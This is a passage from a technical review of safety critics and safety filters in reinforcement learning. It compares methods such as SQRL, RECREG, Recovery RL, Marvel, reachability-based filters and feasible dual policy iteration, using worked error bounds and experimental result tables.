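Here C is 0.4/0.01 = 40, so the bound only guarantees an average error below about 0.6. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a tighter measure, the average of the squared ratio over the pretraining data, which is about 16.4 in this example. Multiplying its square root by the root-mean-square pretraining error of 0.051 gives a bound of 0.206. This bound happens to match the true figure because the errors are nearly proportional to the ratio.

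C can be large even if the policy stays the same. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* allows test episodes to start from different states than the episodes in the dataset.

With a table, engineers can make up for a finite C by collecting more data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), learning a policy within ε of the best one takes on the order of |S|H²C/ε² samples, so a C of 40 requires 40 times as much data as a C of 1. If the best policy visits a pair that the data lacks, C is infinite, and no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data.

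Distribution mismatch is harder to overcome with neural networks, because fitting errors also accumulate through bootstrapping. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) derives a bound in which the fitting error of each update is multiplied by √C/(1 − γ). With C = 40 and γ = 0.95, this factor is about 126, so a fitting error of 0.001 could become an error of 0.13 in the final estimate, which is more than the risk threshold of 0.1 used earlier. This is an upper limit, and the real error may be much smaller, but C is harder to keep low here because it has to cover every distribution that repeated Bellman updates can produce. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) requires a similar condition for networks that learn several tasks together.

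Even good coverage may not be enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) collects results on when an algorithm can learn values from a fixed dataset with a reasonable number of samples. In one result, no algorithm can always do this, even if the data covers every policy and the network can represent the true values. Learning becomes possible if the network also satisfies Bellman completeness, meaning it can represent the result of applying a Bellman update to any function it can represent. The paper shows that with partial coverage, even this condition is not enough for general networks. These results concern worst cases constructed to make any algorithm fail, and learning may be much easier for a particular robot.

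Generalisation may make this mismatch less harmful. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) defines the coefficient through errors instead of visits. It is the largest factor by which a change of policy can increase the squared Bellman error of any function that the network can represent. If low error in region A forces the network to have low error in region B, this coefficient is small, however rarely region B appears in the data.

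Engineers can seldom calculate any of these coefficients, because they would need to know which states a policy will visit before training it. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) criticizes the coefficients for being hard to interpret and for depending on the environment as well as the data. Engineers can at least limit how far the policy drifts. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) shows that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most x in every state, their state distributions differ by at most xγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, a policy that acts differently one time in a hundred could shift its state distribution by up to 0.19. If it acts differently one time in twenty, the bound rises to 0.95, which is too loose to be useful.

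### How the task policy finds the critic's mistakes

The two-region example treats the task policy's visits as fixed, but training keeps changing the policy to increase reward, and the critic's approvals determine which changes persist.

Suppose there are 100 unsafe shortcuts, all more rewarding than any safe route, and the critic has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly classifying each one as safe, independently of the others. The probability that it misclassifies at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The policy is likely to find such a shortcut as it explores, and training then reinforces it because it yields more reward than the safe routes. A critic that correctly rejects 98 per cent of unsafe options will therefore usually leave at least one for the policy to exploit.

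This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a network tends to make similar errors on similar actions. If the 100 shortcuts amount to only 10 independent cases, the probability falls to 18 per cent. The agent also loses reward if a failure ends the episode, so the policy may abandon a shortcut that fails immediately. The policy is most likely to keep using wrongly approved shortcuts that rarely fail, or that fail only after the agent has collected the reward. But a robot with continuous actions has far more than 100 options, and it faces a new set in every state.

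Training pushes a recovery policy more directly toward actions whose risk the critic underestimates, because it rewards low estimated risk. If ten actions all have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 on average. The critic is unbiased for each action, but it underestimates the chosen action's risk by about half on average. The same happens with a task policy whose objective includes the critic's estimate as a penalty.

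Experiments with reward critics show the effect. When Wexler and colleagues gave agents a skilled policy and a newly trained value network, performance usually dropped sharply as soon as the policy began to update. The updates moved the policy towards unfamiliar actions that the network overrated, and the agents needed about 500,000 steps to regain their original performance. They recovered because they kept gathering data and correcting the network. Fujimoto and colleagues note that an agent with a fixed dataset cannot correct its errors this way, and neither can an agent with a frozen safety critic.

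### What RECREG assumes when it uses networks

Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version of RECREG for environments too large for a table. It uses DreamerV3, which trains a network called a world model to predict what will happen next. Before each action, RECREG simulates 512 futures in this model, each starting with the task policy's proposed action and continuing with the backup policy. If the average predicted risk exceeds 0.01, the backup policy acts instead.

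Goodall and Belardinelli state that the tabular results still hold for neural networks if the learned dynamics are "suitably accurate", by analogy with the requirement for tables. With their settings for Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks where the agent works from camera images, the tabular requirement would be a total variation error of at most 0.01/30, or about 0.0003, for every state and action. Nobody can check this by counting visits, because the agent will almost never encounter exactly the same image twice.

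The experiments also depart from the tabular proof by using 512 simulated futures per check, when the proof requires about 106,000 for the same settings. They ignore the proof's cap on the sum of the risk allowances too, because 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over a 1,000-step episode. A probability can never be higher than 1, so a limit of 10 doesn't restrict it, and the theorem gives no guarantee for these experiments.

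A world model may need less coverage than C suggests. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses coefficients that depend on how well the data determines the dynamics along the policy's path. These coefficients are never larger than the ordinary ratio as long as the true dynamics are among the models the learner considers. For example, a model that has learned how a car steers can apply this in places missing from the data.

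The network version has no working guarantee, so the case for it is experimental. Across three Safety Gym tasks, it reduced the violation rate to between a ninth and a twenty-third of an unconstrained agent's, but reward fell by between a fifth and three-fifths. Violations still occurred in every task. The world model also kept learning from the agent's own experience, so its training data changed with the task policy, unlike a frozen critic's.

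## The view that one safety critic can serve many tasks

A safety critic must learn from many failures during pretraining before it can predict them. Pretraining a new critic for every task would mean collecting many failures each time, so several research groups have tried to train one critic and reuse it across tasks.

Supporters of this view argue that neither the reward nor the task policy affects an action's minimum achievable risk. A wet stair, for example, is just as slippery for a robot going to the kitchen as for one going to the front door. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, add that the dynamics are usually the same from place to place. They compare their agent to a hiker, who can cross unfamiliar ground fairly safely because the skill of not falling works almost anywhere. On this view, a critic that estimates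 minimum achievable risk and learns from broad enough data should protect the agent even in tasks its designers never thought of.

The tasks must share a definition of failure. Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One of their safety rules required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A critic for that rule would be useless in a task without divers. Falls, collisions and spills are failures in a much wider range of tasks, so the case for reuse is strongest for critics that predict them.

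### Training a critic on its own filtered behaviour

SQRL, which Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2020, was an early attempt at a reusable critic. Each round of its pretraining has three stages:

1. The agent practises a fairly easy task with no filter. It stores its transitions in a large replay buffer and updates its policy from them with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as task success.
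2. The agent runs a few complete episodes with the filter on, so the current critic can reject actions. These episodes go into a separate, smaller buffer.
3. The critic takes a training step on the smaller buffer, which reduces the error in its safety Bellman equation.

The separate buffer addresses a conflict in the critic's training data. The critic needs examples of many kinds of failure. A reckless policy supplies plenty, but its data also makes cautious actions look dangerous because the agent tends to act recklessly after them. In the filtered episodes, the agent stays cautious after a cautious action.

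A good filter, however, prevents the failures that the critic needs to learn from. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore have the agent look for actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. If the critic has underestimated the risk of such an action, the error shows up during pretraining, when a failure does little harm.

Their code departs from this design in one respect, drawing the next action from the unfiltered policy to compute the critic's training target. They explain that an untrained critic predicts that most actions will fail, so its filter would reject many safe ones. However, the unfiltered policy should normally be riskier than the filtered one, so this choice could also raise the critic's risk estimates. The critic therefore learns from states that the filtered policy visits but estimates the risk of the unfiltered policy, which is a mild form of target mismatch.

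The default settings were a threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7 for the critic. With an exact critic, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so the agent rejects the action. If the failure is seven steps away, the value is 0.08 and the action passes. The check therefore catches only failures within about six steps, although the walking robot's episodes last up to 500 steps. This short horizon probably makes the critic easier to reuse, because fewer of the agent's later choices can affect the estimate. But the critic keeps the agent safe only if six steps are enough to escape any danger.

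Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated settings and gave the competing methods the same two phases of training. SQRL began each new task with a copy of its pretrained task policy. In a navigation task, an agent with unsteady movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1 per cent. With SQRL, the four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to walk faster, about a third as often as an unconstrained robot. A five-fingered hand practised rotating a cube a quarter turn and then had to rotate it an extra eighth. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but it was overly cautious, and the unconstrained policy did better at the task.

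The designers could adjust this caution by changing the threshold. In the navigation task, the agent walked around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between the pits at 0.2.

These are good results, but the new tasks were very similar to the old ones. A robot that walks a third faster still takes up many of the same postures, especially when its policy starts as a copy of the slower one. The experiments support reusing a critic across similar tasks, but they don't show whether a critic trained on walking would help with climbing, for example.

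It is also unclear whether the critic stayed the same while the robot learned the new task. The published algorithm for this phase lists no update to the safety critic, but it also omits updates to the reward critics, which soft actor-critic needs, so the omission may just be shorthand. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a safety layer that can adapt alongside the task policy. An appendix reports much higher task reward for walking robots with "online training" of the critic than without it, but the text refers to both phases and the caption only to pretraining. SQRL is therefore weak evidence that a frozen critic is good enough.

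### Asking whether any policy could still avoid failure

SQRL's critic depends on how one pretraining policy behaved. Designers can remove that dependence by estimating risk under the safest possible policy. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, does this by computing the states from which failure is unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give its central equation for an environment without randomness:

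V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here ℓ(s) is a margin that is negative in a failure state and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to an obstacle. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible from s onwards. If V(s) is negative, no policy can avoid failure.

Suppose a car is 13 metres from a wall and needs 15 metres to stop. It brakes as hard as it can, and its margin goes from 13 to 8, 4, 1, −1 and finally −2. V is the lowest margin on the best available path, so it is −2 in all of these states, even the first, where the current margin is 13. If the car needed only 11 metres to stop, V would be 2. A filter lets the task policy act while V is above zero and otherwise hands control to the policy that maximises V, regardless of where the car was going.

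To learn V with a neural network, designers usually add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Discounting makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also makes the boundary between safe and unsafe states less accurate. With γ = 0.9, the car at 13 metres gets a value of about 1.2 even though it can no longer avoid a crash, so the filter leaves the task policy in control. One step later, at 8 metres, the value is −0.14 and the filter brakes, but too late. With γ = 0.99, the value at 13 metres is about −1.7, which is much closer to the true value. Designers can also set the threshold above zero, as Nakamura and colleagues do to allow for numerical errors and delays.

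V measures how close the agent will come to failure, while SQRL's critic measures how likely failure is. The difference matters when outcomes are random, because V is usually extended to that case by averaging it over the possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 5 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise, the average is 4.3, and the filter approves the action despite a 10 per cent chance that it will make failure certain. Nakamura and colleagues mention that designers could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead.

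### Safety filters that work from camera images

Reachability analysis traditionally needs exact dynamics and a formula for failure. There is no good formula for spilling sweets out of a soft bag, although people can easily see when it has happened. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train a world model on recorded images and actions. The model compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier trained on images labelled "safe" or "unsafe" provides the margin ℓ. They then learn V from trajectories simulated in the world model, so the real robot doesn't have to fail again.

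They first tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because they could compute exactly which states were safe. The image-based filter made false-safe errors in 0.3 per cent of states and false-unsafe errors in 2.1 per cent. A learned filter with access to the car's true position and dynamics had rates of 1.1 and 0.8 per cent. From 250 starting points where the obstacle was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it 240 times and the policy with access to the true position and dynamics avoided it 246 times.

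In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The task policy already had a penalty for toppling blocks but often toppled them anyway. Nakamura and colleagues ran the policy 50 times with each filter.

| Filter on the task policy | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
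| SQRL-style critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL-style critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The SQRL-style critic was very sensitive to its threshold, and the latent filter was better on every measure. This comparison does not test SQRL's choice of target, because Nakamura and colleagues trained both critics under policies optimized only for safety. It compares two ways of expressing the same danger. The gap between 20 and 28 per cent also amounts to only four runs. Coverage was tested under favourable conditions, since 90 per cent of each batch used to train the world model came from the same task policy that the filter was later applied to.

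The test on a real robot arm is more informative about reuse. Nakamura and colleagues trained one filter to prevent spills from an open bag of sweets, then used it with a human operator and with two policies that had learned from demonstrations. The filter stopped the operator from pulling the bag up sharply by its closed end, slowed sideways movements, and did not interfere with a safe grasp. One of the learned policies was careful and spilled a single sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. The other had learned from a bag whose opening was sealed, so it lifted the open bag upside down. The filter cut this policy's spill rate by 63.6 per cent, but the policy still spilled something in about a quarter of its filtered runs.

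So the same filter can serve quite different policies. But they all handled the same kind of bag, and the 1,300 training recordings consisted of 150 careful lifts, 150 spills and 1,000 runs of random actions.

### Dead ends and backup policies

Designers can aim for the safest possible policy and still work with failure probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' method for avoiding dead ends trains a recovery policy and a critic together on a fixed dataset. The critic estimates the recovery policy's risk, and the recovery policy changes to reduce that estimate, so the pair should move towards the minimum achievable risk.

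Each such improvement can exploit the critic's errors about unrecorded actions. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues use expectile regression, which weights overestimates and underestimates differently. In effect, the critic estimates the risk of the better recorded actions in each state without scoring unrecorded ones. They still let the recovery policy choose unrecorded actions, because an unknown action is a better choice when every recorded action in a state ended in a crash. A version that could only imitate recorded actions was unsafe.

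Once the task policy starts learning, they freeze both the critic and the recovery policy, which keeps the filtered environment stable.

They compared the method with the earlier recovery-policy method of Thananjeyan and colleagues on five simulated driving and walking tasks. The results mostly favour the new method, with some exceptions:

| Simulated task | Method | Average reward | Violations during training | Test episodes with a violation |
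|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Dead-end method | 14.1 | 236 | 3.5% |
| PointGoal1 | Earlier recovery method | 1.2 | 408 | 7.8% |
| CarGoal1 | Dead-end method | 15.4 | 786 | 9.1% |
| CarGoal1 | Earlier recovery method | 1.8 | 1,006 | 4.3% |
| DoggoGoal1 | Dead-end method | 7.0 | 706 | 4.8% |
| DoggoGoal1 | Earlier recovery method | 7.0 | 546 | 22.0% |

The large gains in reward on the first two tasks fit the theory that a critic for the safest policy rejects fewer useful actions. But the methods also differed in how they trained their critics, whether they froze them, and what thresholds they used, so the choice of target may not explain all of the gains.

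Zhang and colleagues also attached the frozen critic and recovery policy to task policies that had trained without them. An unconstrained policy that failed in 75 per cent of PointGoal1 episodes had no failures in 500 test episodes with the filter, though its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. In DoggoGoal1, the failure rate fell from 91 to 0.2 per cent, but the recovery policy acted on 78 per cent of steps. These results are strong evidence that one critic can protect several policies, but weaker evidence that it can do so on new tasks. Each policy did the same task in the same environment, and half of the critic's data came from an agent trained there with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that also produced the unconstrained policy.

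RECREG has the same ideal target. Goodall and Belardinelli train its backup policy without discounting, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

They chose this target because they think a critic for the executed policy can reject too many actions. A critic for the backup policy approves more actions as that policy improves, up to every action the risk limit allows.

The experiments are consistent with this argument. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, another shield with formal guarantees, in four small environments with known dynamics. RECREG earned more reward in all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world called ColourBomb, and both shields met the safety targets to within sampling error. In Seaquest, RECREG's neural-network version scored higher than the other safe methods and kept violations low. These results support the choice of target.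 However, RECREG learned its critic and task policy together in each environment, so the experiments did not test whether a critic from one task works in another.

### One safety policy, many goals

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues came closer to testing reuse directly. Their task policy receives a target position as input, and each new target is in effect a new task. The safety policy never receives the target. They used two simulated systems, a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a point on a track and a drone that has to fly to a point in the air. If left alone, the pole falls over and the drone crashes.

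They first trained the safety policy for at least 2 million steps in a simulator that could start it in any state. Then they froze the safety policy and its critics and trained a new task policy from scratch.

For each state and action, the critics estimate how many steps the safety policy would need to get back to a stable region and how close it would come to failure on the way. The number of steps alone is unreliable because it is finite for states the safety policy can rescue and infinite for all others, while a neural network's output changes smoothly. The network therefore tends to give a finite number to unrecoverable states near the boundary. The distance to failure corrects for this. The critics also predict a spread of outcomes instead of an average, and the agent uses the mean of the worst 10 per cent to decide which policy acts.

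An unconstrained agent reached about 98 per cent of the cart's targets. The safe agent reached about 70 per cent, partly because some targets were close to the ends of the track, but it made at most 27 mistakes in half a million training steps. With the drone, it made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps and reached almost as many targets as the unconstrained agent. In some runs with the cart and some with the drone, it made no mistakes.

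The frozen critics therefore worked for a range of goals, but all of those goals lay in a space where the safety policy had trained in simulation. The best rule for switching between policies also differed between the cart and the drone.

### The task policy still chooses the next action

A critic with a sensible target can still overstate safety, depending on how the agent queries it. In the legged-robot experiments of Yu and colleagues, the protective policy's state value overstated safety because it did not account for the task policy's next action.

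They address this with a one-step safety estimator. To train it, they collect states that the two policies visit. From each state, the task policy takes one action, and they record the protective policy's value for the next state. A network then learns to predict this value from the original state.

Yu and colleagues compared the estimator with the plain protective value on four simulated robots, after moving the robots to altered test conditions. Average task reward rose from 1,081 to 1,701 for the one-legged Hopper and from 1,383 to 1,656 for the two-legged Walker2D. It barely changed for the more stable HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called A1. They suggest that an unstable robot relies more on the protective policy to stay upright, so a single task action does more harm. Both versions allowed at most two failed trials while the robot adjusted its switching thresholds, so the comparison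 shows a difference in reward and not in the number of falls.

The same experiments offer some support for reusable safety policies, since standing still is more robust to changes in the dynamics than running is. In three of the test environments, the protective policies stayed safe for 75 to 100 per cent of the maximum episode length, while the task policies stayed safe for only 15 to 30 per cent.

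The one-step estimator loses part of the benefit of a reusable critic, however, because it is built around one task policy and engineers have to retrain it when that policy changes. A state-action critic avoids this retraining. If Q(s, a) is the risk of taking action a and then behaving protectively, the agent can use it to check any action the task policy proposes. The one-step estimator predicts the same quantity, but only for the policy it was trained on. RECREG and the dead-end method both check proposed actions with a state-action critic. Nakamura and colleagues have a critic that scores only states, so they use the world model to predict the state a proposed action leads to and score that.

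A state-action critic only helps if the agent gives it the task policy's action. In the cart and drone experiments, the safety policy takes over when its own action looks too risky, and the agent considers the task policy's action only when deciding whether to hand control back. With the main settings for the cart, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues present evidence that this was due to a lack of pretraining in those states, but ignoring the task policy's next action in the takeover check may have made the problem worse.

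### The right target still needs the right data

The state-action critic resolves the objection in theory, but it has more to learn because it must be accurate for every action a future task policy might propose, including actions a protective policy would never take.

Actions missing from the training data can make a safety filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the simulated car's world model on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The filter then classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the obstacle. Training still targeted the safest possible policy, but the data limited it to policies that never turned right. Failures missing from the data could have the opposite effect, since the critic might never learn that some action is dangerous.

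Engineers may not notice such gaps before the agent runs into them. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained four safety policies for the cart, changing only the random seed. One allowed no mistakes in three full runs of task learning, and the worst allowed more than 25. Shortly before a typical mistake, the critics, which had started from different random parameters, disagreed strongly, a sign that they had little training on those states and actions. The researchers suggest using this disagreement to trigger an earlier handover, and continuing to train the safety policy while the agent learns its task.

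## The view that the critic must keep learning with the task policy

Engineers have to collect pretraining data before they know which states the task policy will visit, because those states depend on what the policy learns from reward. Many researchers therefore want the critic to keep learning from the policy it restricts. Each step of task learning adds a transition from the states where the agent is using the critic. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) notes that without this data, a policy trained offline may reach states and actions that its dataset covers poorly, which leaves the critic miscalibrated and makes later updates unstable.

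Even a little data from the current executed policy helps a lot. If a share m of the critic's training data comes from this policy, each state-action pair's share of the data is at least m times its share of the policy's visits. The concentrability coefficient C therefore cannot exceed 1/m, however poor the rest of the data is. In the earlier two-region example, where C was 40, drawing a tenth of the data from the executed policy would raise region B's share from 1 to 4.9 per cent and lower C to about 8. This bound holds only for the policy that supplied the new data, so the critic has to keep learning as the policy changes.

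### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2020, is an early and influential version of this approach. It starts with an offline dataset that contains violations but doesn't need to show the task being completed. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any. To collect the data, the researchers guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. Of the 20,000 recorded transitions, 363 contained violations. In a maze task with camera images, 3,466 of 20,000 transitions did.

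The researchers then train the critic on this dataset for 10,000 steps, using the safety Bellman equation. They train two copies of the critic and use the higher risk estimate, which makes underestimates less likely.

The recovery policy also learns before the task begins and has two versions. The model-free version is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version learns to predict the environment's dynamics, simulates many sequences of actions, and chooses the one with the lowest total estimated risk.

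Once the task begins, the recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 across the tasks. The agent stores every step in two buffers. If the task policy proposes driving towards a wall and the recovery policy backs away instead, the safety buffer records "back away", because the critic has to learn what the executed action did. The task buffer records "drive towards the wall", with the state and reward that resulted from backing away.

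This deliberate mislabelling teaches the task policy that proposing to drive at the wall gets it no closer to the goal. With the true label, it would learn only about backing away and might go on proposing the same dangerous action. (When the researchers removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.)

The safety buffer starts with the whole offline dataset, and the agent adds each executed transition to it. After every step, the critic trains on a batch of 1,000 transitions from this buffer. The recovery policy also keeps learning.

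Zhang and colleagues treat this critic as evaluating the task policy. They conclude that the recovery policy can plan only one step ahead, choosing the action after which the task policy would be least dangerous. But the published equations use the executed policy, so the critic can account for several consecutive recovery steps.

### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by adding one to its number of successes and one to its number of violations, then dividing the first total by the second. Across six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each method, Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method.

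A method can achieve a high ratio through caution as well as skill. In the block task with an additional moving arm to avoid, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method. The model-free version was much weaker in both block tasks, and the researchers suspect that planning with a model helps make up for errors in the critic.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was usually already acting when a violation happened, but the share of such violations varied a lot. When it wasn't acting, the critic had made a false-safe error.

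| Task | Recovery policy already acting, model-free version | Recovery policy already acting, model-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze with camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot with camera images | 0% | not tested |

On the surgical robot, the critic never detected the danger, even though it kept learning throughout the task. It had only 6,000 offline transitions to learn from and had to estimate distances from small camera images. Continued learning evidently doesn't remove false-safe errors within the length of a real experiment.

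The main comparisons also do not show that the updates caused Recovery RL's success, since most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic design and differed mainly in the recovery policy. In an ablation on the block task, turning off the updates did much less harm than skipping pretraining.

### Correcting the critic before the agent acts

Recovery RL trains its critic in the same way before and during the task. Many offline methods do not, and their critics can mislead an agent as soon as it starts to learn online. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents Marvel, the full method behind the rank correlations discussed earlier. Marvel penalises the task policy for estimated future cost, with a weight λ, but doesn't block any actions.

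The pretrained cost critic predicts high costs for unfamiliar actions and low costs for familiar ones, which discourages the agent from leaving the region the dataset covers. In BallCircle, a simulated task with a cost limit of 20 per episode, an agent that simply continued from its pretrained networks ended with a reward of 177, while one that started from scratch reached 242.

Marvel's first step, Value Pre-Alignment, applies the refitting described earlier to both the reward and cost critics before the agent acts. Marvel also adds a small bonus to both critics' estimates where the policy's choice of action is uncertain. The bonus has twice as much weight for reward as for cost, to encourage exploration.

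They prove a bound on the remaining error after K rounds of refitting:

error ≤ √(C · ε)/(1 − γ) + γ^K · (initial error)

Here ε is the fitting error, and C measures how the offline policy's visits compare with the dataset. The second term shrinks quickly. With γ = 0.99, less than 1 per cent of the initial error remains after 500 rounds. More rounds do not reduce the first term, which depends on the quality of the data and the network.

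This C describes the policy at the start of online learning, so the bound no longer applies once the policy changes. Pre-alignment can therefore correct a misleading training objective, but it can't supply data about states the agent has not yet visited. Chen and colleagues also found that the refitted critics tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which they welcome because it encourages exploration. That may be acceptable when an episode is allowed 20 units of cost, but in a critic that decides whether a robot may take a dangerous step, optimism about risk leads to false-safe errors.

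### Setting the penalty weight

The offline phase doesn't provide a useful value for λ. In BallCircle, one offline method arrived at a λ of about 1,500, while online learning needed about 0.65. The usual approach is to start λ at zero and raise it in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the limit, but the policy can then violate the limit for a long time.

Marvel adjusts λ with a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering. The controller responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. Marvel also adjusts the strength of these responses. If the recent average cost is 40 and the limit is 20, it strengthens the responses to the current and accumulated excess by about 2 per cent at each update. If the average is 10, it weakens them by 4 or 5 per cent. It strengthens the response to the rate of change when costs fluctuate more.

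Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The table gives the final reward for half of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task (cost limit 20) | Training from scratch | Continuing without correction | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 242 (10.9) | 177 (18.5) | 604 (19.8) |
| BallRun | 315 (5.6) | 132 (23.0) | 307 (5.5) |
| CarRun | 294 (7.2) | 391 (16.9) | 548 (18.2) |
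| HalfCheetah | 1,074 (28.8) | 974 (15.4) | 1,543 (20.3) |
| DroneCircle | 0.8 (28.8) | 0.6 (18.3) | 118 (22.2) |

Marvel earned more reward than continuing without correction in all ten tasks. But it finished slightly above the cost limit in two tasks, and in five tasks another method earned more reward while staying within the limit.

Marvel needed both pre-alignment and its controller. With the controller but no pre-alignment, the agent learned about as poorly as one that continued without correction. With pre-alignment but the usual way of adjusting the penalty weight λ, costs took much longer to fall. With only the reward critic corrected, costs in CarRun rose sharply above the limit. Even the full method can cause a burst of cost early on, because pre-alignment sends the agent into new regions before λ has adjusted.

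### The safety paradox

The main objection to continued learning is that a safer agent produces fewer examples of failure, which its critic needs in order to recognise danger. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Rewards, by contrast, become more common as an agent gets better at earning them. With fewer failures to learn from, the critic becomes less accurate, which can make the agent less safe again.

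They analyse the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first failure. This is the discounted safety value from the first section. Suppose engineers estimate it by running the policy K times from the same state and averaging the results. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

Both terms grow with σ, and the second also grows with μ. A second theorem shows that a safer policy has a larger σ in states that are far from failure but eventually lead to it. The theorem assumes that at each step the agent is at least as likely to move closer to failure as further away, that it can't cross the distance in one jump, and that the time it spends on the first part of the path is only weakly correlated with the time it spends on the rest.

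A random walk makes this concrete. An agent stands 10 steps from a cliff and moves one step towards it with probability p, or one step away otherwise. With p = 0.9, it falls after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With p = 0.6, it takes 50 steps on average, and the standard deviation is 35. (Yang and colleagues use a similar example, but their formula multiplies the variance for one step of progress by the square of the distance, when it should multiply it by the distance. The trend is the same.)

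For γ = 0.97 and 100 runs, the bound on the relative error rises from about 2 per cent for the reckless agent to over 500 per cent for the safer one. The actual expected error is much smaller, rising from about 0.6 to 5 per cent. The error is therefore larger for the safer agent in this example, but the theorem gives only an upper bound and doesn't show that the error gets that large. The bound's second term also doesn't shrink with more runs, although an average of independent runs becomes more accurate as runs are added.

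A larger relative error may also leave the agent's decisions unchanged. The true discounted risks in the example are about 0.69 and 0.30, so with a threshold of 0.1, a critic with a 5 per cent error would still classify both as unsafe. The error matters most when the true risk is close to the threshold.

A more basic problem is that neural networks can learn poorly from rare violations. When nothing was done to correct the imbalance, violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored data by the end of training in nearly all of Yang and colleagues' test environments. A batch of 256 transitions would then contain fewer than three violations on average, and the network could achieve a low loss while underestimating the risk in unusual states.

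### Causing violations on purpose

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, adds a second policy trained to violate the safety constraint by maximising the risk estimate of its own separate critic. A limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps its actions close to the main policy's. Whenever the main critic rates more than 95 per cent of recent state-action pairs as safe, the violation-seeking policy collects half of the new data, while the total amount of data stays the same.

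On its own, this would create another distribution mismatch, because the critic would train on many more violations than the main policy causes. Yang and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each sample by how much more or less likely it was under the main policy.

Suppose a fall requires three particular actions in a row. The main policy takes each one with probability 0.1, so on average it falls once in 1,000 attempts. The violation-seeking policy takes each with probability 0.5 and falls 125 times in 1,000. Each of its falls gets a weight of 0.2³, or 0.008, so the 125 falls together count as one. The expected estimate is the same as with the main policy's data, but it is much less noisy. In 1,000 attempts, the main policy would have a 37 per cent chance of producing no falls.

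The weights shrink with every step at which the policies differ, and over a long episode they can become too small to be useful. The KL limit helps prevent this. The method estimates the weight of each state from the single path that led there, so the correction is approximate.

The researchers tested the method on 14 simulated navigation and movement tasks, with five runs of each. Averaged over all tasks, it had the lowest cost of any method and was almost tied for the highest return. For some of these tasks, the table compares it with the same algorithm without the second policy. Cost is the number of steps per episode that violated the constraint, averaged over the last tenth of training.

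| Task | Cost without second policy | Cost with second policy | Return without second policy | Return with second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
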